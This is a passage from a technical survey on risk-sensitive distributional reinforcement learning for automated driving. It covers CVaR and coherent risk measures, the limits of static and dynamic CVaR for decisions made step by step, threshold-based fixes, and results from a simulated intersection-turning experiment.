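The same crash penalty no longer gives a match when the tail holds more than one kind of bad outcome. Suppose going now can also leave the ego vehicle stranded in the middle of the junction behind a queue, with a return of −100 and a probability of 20%, while the crash probability stays at 3%. With α at 0.7, going now scores −17.7. If the designer changes only the crash penalty, it must be 1,977 instead of 1,463 to match this score. The designer could also match it by raising both penalties, to 1,463 for a crash and 177 for being stranded.

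With α at 0.1, no fixed pair of penalties reproduces CVaR. The worst tenth of outcomes consists of the 3% that are crashes and 7 of the 20 percentage points of stranding, which gives a score of −370. If the probability of stranding rises from 20% to 60%, the worst tenth is unchanged, so the score is still −370. With a fixed reward, every extra percentage point of stranding lowers the mean. CVaR weights an outcome by its rank among the action's possible outcomes, whereas a fixed reward assigns it the same value in every situation.

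Under CVaR, the planner's choice can reverse because of an outcome that is the same for both actions. In the two-outcome example with α at 0.7, the planner waits. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the other car turns off early and the ego vehicle gets 100 whichever action it chose, while the outcomes in the remaining 80% of cases are as before. Going now scores 43.0 and waiting 40, so the planner goes. Maximizing the mean of a fixed reward cannot produce this reversal, because the shared outcome adds the same amount to both means. Expected utility theory rules out such reversals through its independence axiom, which Yaari's theory drops. Dabney and colleagues point out that people break the axiom too. That helps explain human behaviour but is little reason for a car to do the same, since crossing in front of the other driver is just as dangerous as before if that driver does not turn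 off.

Skalse and Abate describe a similar limit for utility curves. In some simple environments a designer can build an ordinary reward that reproduces the curve, but this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

### Changing the level after training

An operator can change a risk criterion without retraining, which is an advantage even where a larger penalty would give the same choice. A new α only changes which quantiles the planner averages, whereas a new penalty changes the returns the network has to learn. Training can also use a moderate penalty throughout, which avoids the problem Knox and colleagues describe, where a heavy penalty early on teaches the car to stay parked.

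Having the return distribution lets an operator choose among risk criteria, and CVaR is only one of them. An operator could also pass the 200 estimates through a utility curve before averaging them, or replace each −1,000 with −1,463. With any of these changes, the estimates still assume risk-neutral driving after the first action. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) goes further, with a robot policy that learns a wide range of risk-sensitive behaviours at once and can change its risk parameter without retraining.

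Changing α also has a limited effect, because QR-DQN's 200 estimates leave out any crash less likely than one in 400. In the example, a likelier crash puts at least one estimate at −1,000, which is enough to make the planner wait at any α below 0.135. If the crash is rarer, the planner goes at every α. Lowering α from 0.13 to 0.01 therefore doesn't change the action in either case.

Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight groups that answered had adjusted them by trial and error until the vehicle drove acceptably. It is easy to choose the risk level the same way. Bernhard and colleagues chose 0.7 and −0.2 after a coarse comparison on their training scenarios. One could instead derive the level from an acceptable crash probability. In the example, accepting one crash in 100,000 crossings requires an α of 0.00027, the worst 27 returns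 in every 100,000. A network with 200 quantiles cannot represent that tail, so at this level of safety the accuracy of the learned distribution matters more than the choice of criterion.

### Coherence

Financial researchers have debated for decades which properties a risk measure should have. A *coherent* measure satisfies four axioms. The axioms apply to costs, where higher is worse, so an action's risk is the negative of its score.

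- Monotonicity: if one option costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its risk is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two things together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last of these, subadditivity. Suppose a company runs two cars, and each makes the go decision once, at different intersections, with independent crash risks of 3%. With α at 0.05, VaR is 80 for each car, but the chance that at least one crashes is 5.9%, so VaR for the pair is −920. A company that checked VaR separately for each car would miss the crash risk. CVaR at 0.05 is −568 for each car and −939 for the pair, which is a smaller loss than the sum of −1,136, as subadditivity requires.

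Acerbi and colleagues found the same failure with two bonds that never default together. VaR at 5% is 8.9 for each bond and 27.8 for a portfolio of both, so a manager minimizing VaR would buy only one of them. CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the portfolio. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* shows that the average of all returns at or below VaR can still fail to be coherent when the distribution has jumps.

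In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) brought the argument to robotics. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires a deposit large enough to cover the costs a robot might incur, all measured in money. The size of the deposit is the risk. They argue that a sensible agency would follow the four axioms plus two more. First, when two costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals the sum of the separate ones. Second, two tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

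"How Should a Robot Assess Risk?" defends its axioms by showing how a risk measure that violates them can choose badly. In one example, an option costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. VaR at the 30% level prefers the second because it compares only 2 with 1.99. The paper also criticizes the two usual alternatives, arguing that adjusting the cost function until the mean behaves well can turn into "cost function hacking" and that planning for the worst case is so cautious that a car would never leave its garage. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk.

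The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted mixtures of CVaR at different levels. Equivalently, the distortion function g must be concave, so the weight on each quantile never increases from the worst outcomes to the best. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *On data-driven robust distortion risk measures for non-negative risks with partial information* (2025) state versions of this result. CVaR, the mean and the cautious settings of the Wang and power measures qualify, but VaR and CPW do not. Majumdar and Pavone reserve the name "distortion risk metric" for the measures that qualify, while the finance literature often uses it for VaR too.

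The case for subadditivity is weaker for a single car than for a bank. Acerbi and Tasche value it partly because it makes risk a convex function of the portfolio, so a search for the safest mix cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one. A planner comparing three or four actions needs no such search, and the return is not a convex function of a neural network's weights anyway. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity makes sense for low-level control, where a robot cannot carry out the parts of a task separately. The original argument still holds for a fleet operator or a regulator who adds up risks over many cars.

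For a learned planner, a more important consequence of coherence is that any coherent measure equals the lowest mean return over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as the learned distribution does. Choosing by CVaR at α = 0.7 therefore means choosing by the mean while allowing for the possibility that the network has understated the crash probability by a factor of up to 1.43, or up to ten at α = 0.1. Because this allowance is a multiple, it gives no protection against a crash to which the network assigns zero probability.

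These properties concern a single decision. A planner that applies a coherent measure to the remaining return at every step can still choose actions inconsistent with its earlier choices, which is why the distinction between static and dynamic CVaR matters.

### When the choice of criterion makes no difference

One action has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another when its return is at least as high at every quantile level. All the criteria above are averages of quantiles with nonnegative weights, so none of them can score the dominated action higher. If a crash were impossible, going would return 80 against 40 at every level, and every criterion would score going higher. If a crash were still possible but waiting returned 80, every criterion would score waiting at least as high as going. The criteria can disagree only when the quantile functions cross, as they do in the example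 at the 3% level.

The coherent criteria agree even more often. Since they are mixtures of CVaR, they all prefer an action whose CVaR is higher at every α. In the example, going has the higher CVaR only for α above 0.81, so the choice depends on the criterion.

Many robotics papers add a multiple of the variance to the mean cost, a criterion that can violate dominance. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first costs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its costs are more spread out. Mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second, which has the higher mean cost. A car with this criterion could turn down a faster crossing that was no more dangerous because its outcomes varied more.

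An action that dominates another can still tie with it when α is very low, and this happens in the worst situations. Suppose the ego vehicle is already in the junction, where braking carries a 5% chance of a crash and accelerating carries 40%, with the same returns otherwise. Braking dominates, but with α at 0.02 both actions score −1,000, so the planner could pick either. Braking has a clearly better mean, so a planner with a low risk level needs at least a rule that breaks ties by the mean.

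## What theory says about choosing by CVaR at every step

The scores in the previous section each cover a single choice, but a vehicle that acts every 0.2 seconds makes fifty choices in ten seconds. Picking the action with the best CVaR at every step does not, in general, give the best CVaR for the whole drive, although picking the action with the best mean at every step does give the best mean. Choosing by CVaR at every step may also fail to optimise the usual step-by-step alternative to whole-drive CVaR.

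### Static and dynamic CVaR

*Static CVaR* is the CVaR of the total return, seen from the start of the drive. *Dynamic CVaR* applies CVaR again at every step to the risk of what follows. For a vehicle that acts to maximise it, the dynamic score D satisfies

D(s,a) = CVaR[r + γ maxₐ′ D(s′,a′)]

where the CVaR covers the uncertainty about the reward and the next state, at the same level α each time.

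If a drive has two independent steps, each with a 5% chance of losing 1, and there is no discounting, it loses 2 with a probability of 0.25% and loses 1 with a probability of 9.5%. With α at 5%, static CVaR is the average loss over the worst 5% of drives, which are the 0.25% that lose 2 and another 4.75% that lose 1. That average is (0.25 × 2 + 4.75 × 1)/5, or 1.05. Dynamic CVaR scores the second step as a loss of 1 and adds the worst 5% of the first step, another loss of 1, for a total loss of 2, which only 0.25% of drives suffer.

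Dynamic CVaR also depends on how many steps the same risk is spread over. In the go-or-wait example with α at 0.7, a 3% chance of a crash gave going a score of 33.7. Dynamic CVaR gives the same score if a single step settles whether the other driver stops. If a crash instead requires the other driver to fail to brake at two successive moments, each with a probability of 17.3%, the crash probability is still 3%, but dynamic CVaR divides it by 0.7 twice and scores going at 13.9. If the crash requires ten such failures in a row, each with a probability of 70.4%, each failure's probability exceeds α, so dynamic CVaR treats the crash as certain and scores going at −1,000. Ten steps take two seconds at this planner's rate, so changing the time step can change how cautious the planner is even if α stays the same.

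Lim and Malik (2022) point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that dynamic CVaR can be too optimistic as well as too cautious. Suppose α is 0.5 and a vehicle earns 1 only if two successive events both happen, each with a probability of 60%. It earns nothing in 64% of drives, so the static CVaR is 0, but the dynamic CVaR is 0.04.

Dynamic CVaR is mathematically convenient because it obeys a Bellman equation, repeated updates converge, and some best policy depends only on the current state. It is also *time-consistent*, meaning that a plan that is best at the start of the drive is still best when the vehicle reconsiders it later. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply a static measure repeatedly.

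Static CVaR is *time-inconsistent*. Suppose the ego vehicle has a 5% chance of a delay that costs 60 points before it reaches the intersection, where it faces the same go-or-wait choice as before and waiting returns 40. With α at 0.1 and no discounting, the plan with the best static CVaR is to wait after a smooth trip and go after a delay. That plan scores 13.8, while always waiting scores 10. Delayed trips are among the worst tenth whatever the vehicle does next, so raising their average return raises the CVaR, and going has a higher average return than waiting. A planner that calculated static CVaR from the intersection onward would wait even after a delay.

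To a passenger this is strange caution, because the vehicle takes a 3% chance of a crash when it is running late. Static CVaR is easier to interpret than dynamic CVaR because it describes the worst share of real drives, but it is not necessarily the right goal for a car at every moment.

### A rule that can miss both targets

Risk-sensitive versions of IQN and similar methods use CVaR twice, once when the vehicle acts and once to choose the next action in the training target:

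a′ = argmaxₐ CVaR(Z(s′,a))

The learned distribution covers the whole remaining return, as static CVaR requires, but each choice restarts the CVaR calculation, as in dynamic CVaR. Lim and Malik proved that this step-by-step rule can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor dynamic CVaR. Their proof uses small decision problems with a probability p, a small guaranteed reward ε, and any α between p² + ε and p. The numbers below use p = 0.2, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, without discounting.

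In one problem, the vehicle chooses between two actions in the starting state X1, before any random outcome has occurred. Action A2 gives a certain reward of 0.01. Action A1 has an 80% chance of leading to a state with a reward of 1 and a 20% chance of leading to a state X2, where the reward is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 otherwise. A1 therefore gives no reward in 4% of cases, and its CVaR at α = 10% is 0.6, so the step-by-step rule picks A1. Dynamic CVaR assigns X2 a value of 0, because the 20% chance of no reward there exceeds α. It then assigns A1 a value of 0, because the 20% chance of reaching X2 also exceeds α. The best dynamic policy therefore chooses A2.

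In another problem, the vehicle chooses halfway through. Whatever it does in X1, it has an 80% chance of receiving a reward of 1 and otherwise moves to X2. In X2, action A1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, while A2 always gives 0.01. The rule is applied only to the rewards that follow X2, so it scores A1 at 0 and selects A2. The static CVaR, measured over the whole drive, is then 0.01. Choosing A1 would have raised it to 0.6, because again only 4% of drives would have ended with nothing.

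| When the vehicle chooses | Step-by-step rule | Best dynamic policy | Best static policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any risk has played out | A1 | A2 | A1 |
| Halfway through | A2 | A2 | A1 |

Choosing by CVaR at every step matches only the static optimum when the choice comes early and only the dynamic optimum when it comes late, so it can match neither on a drive with both kinds of choice. A lack of memory does not cause this, because the best policies in both problems depend only on the current state.

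Lim and Malik also tested the rule on three successive choices between a reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a reward with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The best fixed policy takes the more variable reward whenever α is above about 0.63, because independent random variations partly cancel over three steps. The step-by-step rule evaluates the last choice on its own, so it takes the steadier reward there whenever α is below about 0.83. On the Atari game Asterix, with α at 0.25, the rule did worse than a risk-neutral agent on both the mean and the CVaR after 30 million training steps.

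### Why the past matters

Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to the returns the vehicle has already collected. The step-by-step rule tries to maximise the CVaR of the remaining return in every state, but the goal is to maximise the CVaR of the total return from the start. Maximising the mean of either return leads to the same actions, because past rewards add a constant that cannot change the ranking of actions. With CVaR, a loss that looks bad on its own may be harmless to a vehicle that has already collected a large reward.

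The paper's example has two choices in a row, with no discounting and α = 0.1. At each choice, the vehicle can take a gamble that returns 100 with 90% probability and −10 otherwise, or accept a certain loss of 5. Gambling twice returns 200 in 81% of cases, 90 in 18% and −20 in 1%, so its CVaR is (1 × −20 + 9 × 90)/10 = 79. (The paper's table gives 7.9, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) The step-by-step rule starts from the last choice, where the gamble has a CVaR of −10 and the certain loss has a CVaR of −5, so it picks the certain loss. With that choice fixed, gambling first has a CVaR of −15 and taking the loss first has a CVaR of −10. The rule therefore chooses a certain total loss of 10 over a plan that returns at least 90 in 99% of cases.

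Zhou and colleagues address this by making the policy and the learned distribution depend on the entire history of the drive. They proved that each round of evaluating a policy and then improving it cannot lower the score, for any distortion risk measure. They could not prove the same for the faster method of updating from an arbitrary starting estimate, which may never converge. Conditioning on the entire history also takes a lot of computation, because the history grows with every step.

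### A decomposition that works only for a fixed policy

An earlier approach tried to keep the Bellman equation by changing α along the way. If the vehicle can find itself in several states s with probabilities p(s), a 2016 result by Pflug and Pichler splits the static CVaR among them:

CVaR_α(Z) = min_ζ Σₛ ζ(s) · CVaR_α′(Z | s), where α′ = αζ(s)/p(s)

Each weight ζ(s) is the share of the overall tail that comes from state s. The weights sum to 1, and no α′ may exceed 1. In 2015, Chow and colleagues had already used this kind of split to search for the best policy by choosing the best action for every state and every level α′. Other researchers adopted the method, including for motion planning in automated vehicles.

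*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the formula is correct for evaluating a given policy but not for finding the best one. In the paper's counterexample, α is 0.5 and the vehicle starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the vehicle can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with 40% probability and 100 otherwise. With the certain reward, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so the static CVaR is 0. With the gamble, it is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the method returns 4.

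The method goes wrong because it lets the action depend on the weights. In state 1, the gamble is better at any level α′ above 0.6, and the sure option is better below 0.6. The method picks the better option for each candidate weight and only then takes the minimum over weights, which gives 4. A vehicle has to choose its action before the minimum selects the worst outcomes, and no single action achieves 4. The method swaps a maximum over policies with a minimum over weights, which can change the result. Using a finer grid of levels doesn't help. Methods that keep track of the reward collected so far don't have this problem.

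### Carrying a threshold

Those methods start from a different formula for CVaR. Write (x)⁺ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

CVaR_α(Z) = max_b { b − E[(b − Z)⁺]/α }

The term (b − Z)⁺ is the *shortfall*, the amount by which the return falls below a threshold b. Raising b by one point adds one point through the first term and subtracts P(Z < b)/α points through the second. The expression therefore rises until a share α of returns lies below b, so the best b is VaR. At that b, the expression equals the mean of the worst share α of returns.

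The planner now has to maximise over policies as well as thresholds. Swapping the order of two maximisations is always valid, so

max_π CVaR_α(Z) = max_b { b − min_π E[(b − Z)⁺]/α }

For a fixed b, the vehicle only has to minimise the average shortfall. After one step with reward r, the total return is r + γZ′, where Z′ is the return from there on, and

(b − r − γZ′)⁺ = γ((b − r)/γ − Z′)⁺

The vehicle therefore faces the same problem again from the next state, with a new threshold:

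b′ = (b − r)/γ

The pair (s, b) contains all the information about the past that the vehicle needs, because b decreases with rewards and increases with losses. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process in this larger state space.

In the example with the possible delay, the trip to the intersection lowers the return by 0 or 60, so a starting threshold b becomes b or b + 60. The vehicle then picks the action with the smaller average shortfall below this new threshold.

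| Starting threshold b | After a smooth trip | After a delay | Average shortfall | b − shortfall/0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait | Wait | 1.00 | −10 |
| 20 | Wait | Go | 1.62 | 3.8 |
| 40 | Wait | Go | 2.62 | 13.8 |
| 60 | Wait | Go | 22.62 | −166.2 |

The best starting threshold is 40. After a smooth trip, the threshold is still 40. Waiting returns exactly that, while going falls short by 1,040 in 3% of cases. After a delay, the threshold is 100, which is more than either action can return. Every outcome then falls short, so the action with the highest mean has the smallest average shortfall. In general, a vehicle that follows the static optimum acts risk-neutrally when its threshold is above every return it can still get. It takes risk into account only when the threshold is within the range of possible returns.

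Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, give a formula for the risk level that such a policy effectively uses at a later moment. This level is the probability that the remaining return falls below the carried threshold, with a correction when some outcomes land exactly on it. In the example, the level is 1 after a delay and about 0.053 after a smooth trip. The average of these levels, weighted by how often each trip occurs, is the original 0.1. Pflug and Pichler's formula gives the same numbers, and Moghimi and Ku use it only to interpret a policy they found by other means, which Hau and colleagues' result allows.

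### What the repaired methods guarantee

Lim and Malik's own repair keeps one return distribution for each state and action but uses the threshold to choose the next action in the training target:

a′ = argminₐ E[((b − r)/γ − Z(s′,a))⁺]

When the vehicle acts, it picks its first action by ordinary CVaR, sets b to the α-quantile of that action's distribution, and updates b after each reward. If exactly one policy has the best static CVaR, and that policy depends only on the current state, a vehicle that has learned this policy's distributions will follow it. Under a somewhat stronger condition, the training update also leaves those distributions unchanged. It is an open question whether training reaches them from other starting points. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that the update's behaviour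 is generally unknown while the policy is not yet optimal. The delay example violates the assumption that the best policy depends only on the current state, because the best action at the intersection depends on how the trip has gone so far.

Lim and Malik trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options and tested them on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The repaired rule achieved a higher CVaR than the step-by-step rule, with the largest gap at low α.

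Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, drop the assumption by learning a separate distribution for every combination of state and threshold. They track −b, which they call the *stock*. Their theorems cover any objective that meets three conditions. If one set of distributions scores at least as well as another in every state, it must still do so after mixing over states. Multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a preference. When drives have no fixed maximum length, small changes in the returns must cause only proportionally small changes in the score. The average shortfall below a threshold meets all three, and after n rounds of updates the gap to the best score is at most a constant times γⁿ.

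The last condition rules out some natural goals, such as maximising the chance that the return ends above zero. Suppose a vehicle can collect a reward of 1 now or later. With discounting, the later reward is smaller but still positive, so waiting one more step never lowers the score. The update therefore does not distinguish a policy that collects the reward from one that never does. Ávila Pires and colleagues also cite a result for drives of limited length with no discounting, which shows that the only expected utilities methods of this kind can optimise without a carried threshold are the mean and exponential utilities.

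A designer still has to search for the starting threshold. Ávila Pires and colleagues search over a grid and bound the resulting loss in CVaR by 4ε, where the tolerance ε sets both the grid spacing and the allowed error in average shortfall. That bound appears too small when α is low, because CVaR divides the shortfall by α. For example, the average shortfalls of a policy that loses 1 with a probability of 0.1% and a policy that never loses differ by at most 0.001, but their CVaRs at α = 1% differ by 0.1.

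Learning from shortfall has another practical drawback, which Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, set out to remove. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the vehicle receives no signal until the end of the drive, when it learns its shortfall. Their update also converges to the right answer only from carefully chosen starting estimates. Muni and colleagues pay the vehicle at every step for the amount by which the step reduces the shortfall:

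new reward = b⁺ − (b − r)⁺

With the threshold update above, the discounted sum of these rewards equals b⁺ − (b − Z)⁺, where b is the starting threshold. Since b⁺ is fixed once b is chosen, maximising the sum is the same as minimising the shortfall, (b − Z)⁺. If b is −66, for instance, the vehicle can lose 66 points before step penalties start to count, and an immediate crash at −1,000 counts as −934.

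With this reward, each update shrinks the error by a factor of γ from any bounded starting estimate. Muni and colleagues also proved that a version that learns from experience converges, provided the vehicle tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate falls on a standard schedule. One observed step updates the estimates for all thresholds at once, because the new threshold can be calculated from the reward, so a single training run yields a policy for every risk level.

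The guarantee covers a grid of thresholds, and its error bound is γ/(1 − γ) times the grid spacing, divided by α. It assumes that no reward is positive, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a constant from every reward, as long as the subtraction continues after the drive ends. For driving, the bound is loose. With rewards as low as −1,000 and γ at 0.95, thresholds run from −20,000 to 20,000. Muni and colleagues used a grid of 5,000 points, which would give a spacing of 8 over this range. At α = 0.1, the bound is then 1,520, more than the penalty for a collision, though the real error may be much smaller. Their tests used a small grid world, in which a simulated robot avoided craters and switched to a longer, safer route at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6. The tests did not use neural networks, which a vehicle would need.

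### Mixtures of CVaR levels

Moghimi and Ku extend the approach to weighted mixtures of CVaR levels, called *spectral risk measures*, such as an equal weighting of the mean and CVaR at 0.2. The vehicle tracks the discounted return it has collected so far and the current discount factor, because tracking a separate threshold for each CVaR level would make the state too large. It then picks the action that maximises the average of h(total return), where h is a concave function that replaces the single threshold.

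The curve h depends on the return distribution at the start of the drive, which in turn depends on the policy. The algorithm therefore alternates between finding the best policy for the current h and recomputing h from that policy's returns. Moghimi and Ku proved that the objective never falls from one round to the next and never exceeds the best achievable score, but they did not prove that it reaches that score. For plain CVaR, searching over all starting thresholds finds the best score, but searching over whole curves would take too much computation.

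Their experiments give mixed evidence on how much the theory matters in practice. In a simulated trading task with α at 0.5, their method reached a CVaR of 0.27 and an earlier static method 0.28, against 0.14 for the step-by-step rule. With α at 0.2, the step-by-step rule had the best CVaR, −0.17 against −0.21 and −0.27. In a simulated Moon landing with wind, results varied so much between training runs that the methods were hard to tell apart, and the earlier static method did no better than the step-by-step rule. The best average CVaR at 0.2 came from an agent trained on an equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at 0.2. An agent trained on CVaR alone ignores its good outcomes, which can make learning harder, and this may matter more than the choice between static and step-by-step objectives.

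Other researchers adjust the policy directly, without learning which action is best in each state. Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024), in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that such a method for static CVaR converges to a policy that small changes don't improve, which may be only a local optimum. Their policy depends only on the current state, so it could not follow the plan of waiting after a smooth trip and going after a delay.

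### When only the acting vehicle uses CVaR

None of the theorems above covers execution-only risk selection, because its training target stays risk-neutral. Some of its properties still follow directly from the definitions.

If the estimates are accurate, the vehicle picks the action with the best static CVaR from the current state, assuming it returns to risk-neutral driving at the next step. Making one cautious choice and then driving risk-neutrally therefore gives a CVaR from that state at least as good as that of risk-neutral driving throughout.

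The guarantee does not extend further, because the vehicle makes another cautious choice at the next step. Zhou and colleagues' two gambles show how much this can matter. At the start, the execution-only vehicle assumes it will also take the second gamble, so it scores the first at 79 and takes it. At the second choice, the gamble scores −10 and the sure payment −5, so the vehicle pays.

| Where CVaR applies | Choices | Total return | Mean | CVaR at 10% |
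|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (risk-neutral) | Gamble, gamble | 200 (81%), 90 (18%), −20 (1%) | 178 | 79 |
| In training and when acting | Pay, pay | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Only when acting | Gamble, pay | 95 (90%), −15 (10%) | 84 | −15 |

Selecting actions by CVaR only at execution lowers the CVaR of the whole sequence from 79 to −15, so this method can give a worse CVaR than risk-neutral driving.

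This example depends on a large gain at one step offsetting a small loss at another, but no later gain offsets a serious crash. Suppose the vehicle meets two intersections in a row, each with the go-or-wait returns from the delay example, and α is 0.1. Waiting at both has the best static CVaR, and both the execution-only rule and the step-by-step rule choose it. The rules are more likely to choose differently when the losses are delays, discomfort and other everyday losses, which can make up much of the tail when α is large.

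Execution-only selection can also leave a vehicle stuck. In the earlier example with discounting, waiting one step and then going scored slightly better than going now. If nothing at the intersection changes, the planner makes the same comparison 0.2 seconds later and waits again, so the vehicle never goes.

The main argument for the method is that an operator can change α to suit the traffic. Luo and colleagues argue that many tasks need caution in only some states, and give the example of a nearly empty highway, where a driver can follow the road at the speed limit. In a small maze where one square had a very uncertain reward, the cautious and risk-neutral routes required different actions only at the start. An execution-only planner could use a low α near a blocked intersection and α = 1 on an open road.

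The best policy for static CVaR uses different effective levels in different states, which gives some support to varying the level. But those levels depend on the return the vehicle has already collected, so they can rise after the vehicle is delayed, making the policy less cautious when an operator might want more caution. An operator who ties α to the traffic is making a separate judgement about where caution is worth the loss in expected return. Like execution-only selection, Muni and colleagues' method offers a choice of levels, because it produces policies for all of them in one run. However, the level is set at the start of the drive, and changing it later means choosing a new threshold and restarting the calculation from the current state.

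## Simulated driving with the risk criterion added after training

Theory shows that applying a risk criterion only at execution can make a sequence of choices worse, but not how often this happens in traffic. In an early driving test of the method, presented at the 2019 IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, Bernhard and colleagues found that choosing actions by CVaR instead of the mean cut collisions in simulation by more than half. Part of that gain seems to have come from correcting the network's mistakes rather than from caution about other drivers.

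### The intersection experiment

The ego vehicle starts from a standstill at a T-intersection and has to turn onto a road where the other cars have right of way. The four scenarios are a right turn with up to two other cars, a left turn with up to two, a left turn with up to four, and a right turn with a platoon (a line of cars one behind another). The other cars start at 29 to 36 km/h, with gaps of about 7, 16 or 20 metres between cars in the same lane, so even the largest gap passes in about two seconds. A run ends when the ego vehicle completes the turn, collides or reaches the 14-second time limit.

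The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Passive drivers also brake for a turning car, while aggressive drivers react only to each other. Before each run, one random draw makes the other cars either all passive or all aggressive. The planner receives only the current positions and velocities, so it cannot use one car's reaction to predict the next car's.

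The planner controls only the acceleration along a fixed path, choosing −3, 0, 2 or 5 m/s² every 0.2 seconds. The rewards are as before (100 for crossing, −1,000 for a collision, −5 per step). Bernhard and colleagues trained an ordinary DQN and a QR-DQN with 200 quantiles per action. For each scenario, they trained separate networks for traffic with only aggressive drivers and for mixed traffic, in which half of the runs had passive drivers. They tested every planner on 10,000 runs per scenario, using starting situations from a separate test set.

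The CVaR planner uses the same trained network as the plain QR-DQN planner and differs only in averaging the lowest 70% of the quantiles (α = 0.7) when it picks an action. The results below are averages over the four scenarios.

| Other drivers | Planner | Collisions | Ran out of time | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | DQN | 6.98% | 24.75% | 7.45 s |
| Mixed | QR-DQN, mean | 1.68% | 0% | 5.16 s |
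| Mixed | QR-DQN, CVaR | 0.70% | 0% | 6.19 s |
| All aggressive | DQN | 3.09% | 0% | 6.12 s |
| All aggressive | QR-DQN, mean | 2.10% | 0% | 5.27 s |
| All aggressive | QR-DQN, CVaR | 1.18% | 0% | 5.43 s |

The largest drop in mixed traffic, from 6.98% with DQN to 1.68% with plain QR-DQN, does not come from risk sensitivity, because both choose actions by the mean. One bad training run may also have contributed. DQN's time-out rate of 24.75% over four scenarios is about what a planner would get if it froze nearly every time in one scenario and never in the others. Bernhard and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum in the policy DQN learned. In the scenario whose training they plot, DQN's success rate in mixed traffic fluctuated widely, while QR-DQN's settled smoothly.

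The risk criterion accounts for the further drop from 1.68% to 0.70%. How much time it adds depends heavily on the scenario, as the mixed-traffic results for QR-DQN show.

| Scenario | Mean: collisions, time | CVaR: collisions, time | Wang: collisions, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, up to 4 cars | 2.06%, 5.34 s | 1.08%, 5.43 s | 0.88%, 5.46 s |
| Left turn, up to 2 cars | 0.61%, 4.76 s | 0.08%, 4.84 s | 0.09%, 4.88 s |
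| Right turn, up to 2 cars | 2.90%, 3.57 s | 1.64%, 3.67 s | 1.59%, 3.70 s |
| Right turn, platoon | 1.15%, 6.98 s | 0%, 10.83 s | never crossed |

In the first three scenarios, CVaR prevented 43% to 87% of collisions and added about a tenth of a second to the crossing time. In the platoon scenario, it prevented all collisions but made the ego vehicle wait much longer at the entrance, which accounts for over 90% of the rise in average crossing time.

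With the Wang measure at −0.2, the ego vehicle never got past the platoon within 14 seconds. This is surprising because the two criteria were almost equally cautious in the go-or-wait example. Bernhard and colleagues do not explain the failure, but it fits the trap in which an execution-only planner keeps preferring to wait one more step. CVaR took 10.83 of the 14 seconds allowed, so it may have been close to the same trap. The paper's tuning runs had suggested that Wang became too conservative only below −0.4, but each setting was judged by its average over all four scenarios, which can hide a complete failure in one.

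### One avoided crash

Bernhard and colleagues examine a single run, a right turn with two other cars. DQN and plain QR-DQN crashed, while both risk-sensitive planners completed the turn. At the start, the hardest braking had the best mean and CVaR, because every other action had a long tail of bad returns. The distributional planners rolled backwards slightly, since nothing in the reward discouraged it.

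The planners first chose different actions after 1.2 seconds. The return distributions for the four actions were similar at the high end and differed mainly in how far their tails extended toward bad returns. QR-DQN, using the mean, chose the strongest acceleration, 5 m/s², because that action's likely good returns outweighed its long tail. The CVaR planner averaged only the worst 70% of returns, which gave the tail more weight, and chose 2 m/s². Over one second, the difference between those accelerations amounts to 1.5 metres and 3 m/s of speed, which was enough to avoid the crash. By 2.8 seconds the CVaR planner was also choosing full acceleration, and it finished the turn.

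The other drivers in this run were passive, although the planner could not observe this, so the crash did not come from a hidden aggressive driver, which is the danger the method was meant to address. A passive driver can still hit a car that pulls out, because no car in the simulation can brake harder than 4 m/s².

The plots of the learned return distributions for this run go down only to about −250. With these rewards, a crash two seconds ahead gives a return of −670, and a crash would have to be about seven seconds ahead to give −250. The average crossing in this scenario takes less than four seconds. Either the plots leave out the lowest returns, or the network had learned that a crash was possible without learning how bad it would be. The second explanation would be unsurprising, since the quantile Huber loss is slow to push low estimates down to rare, extreme returns.

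### Caution or correction

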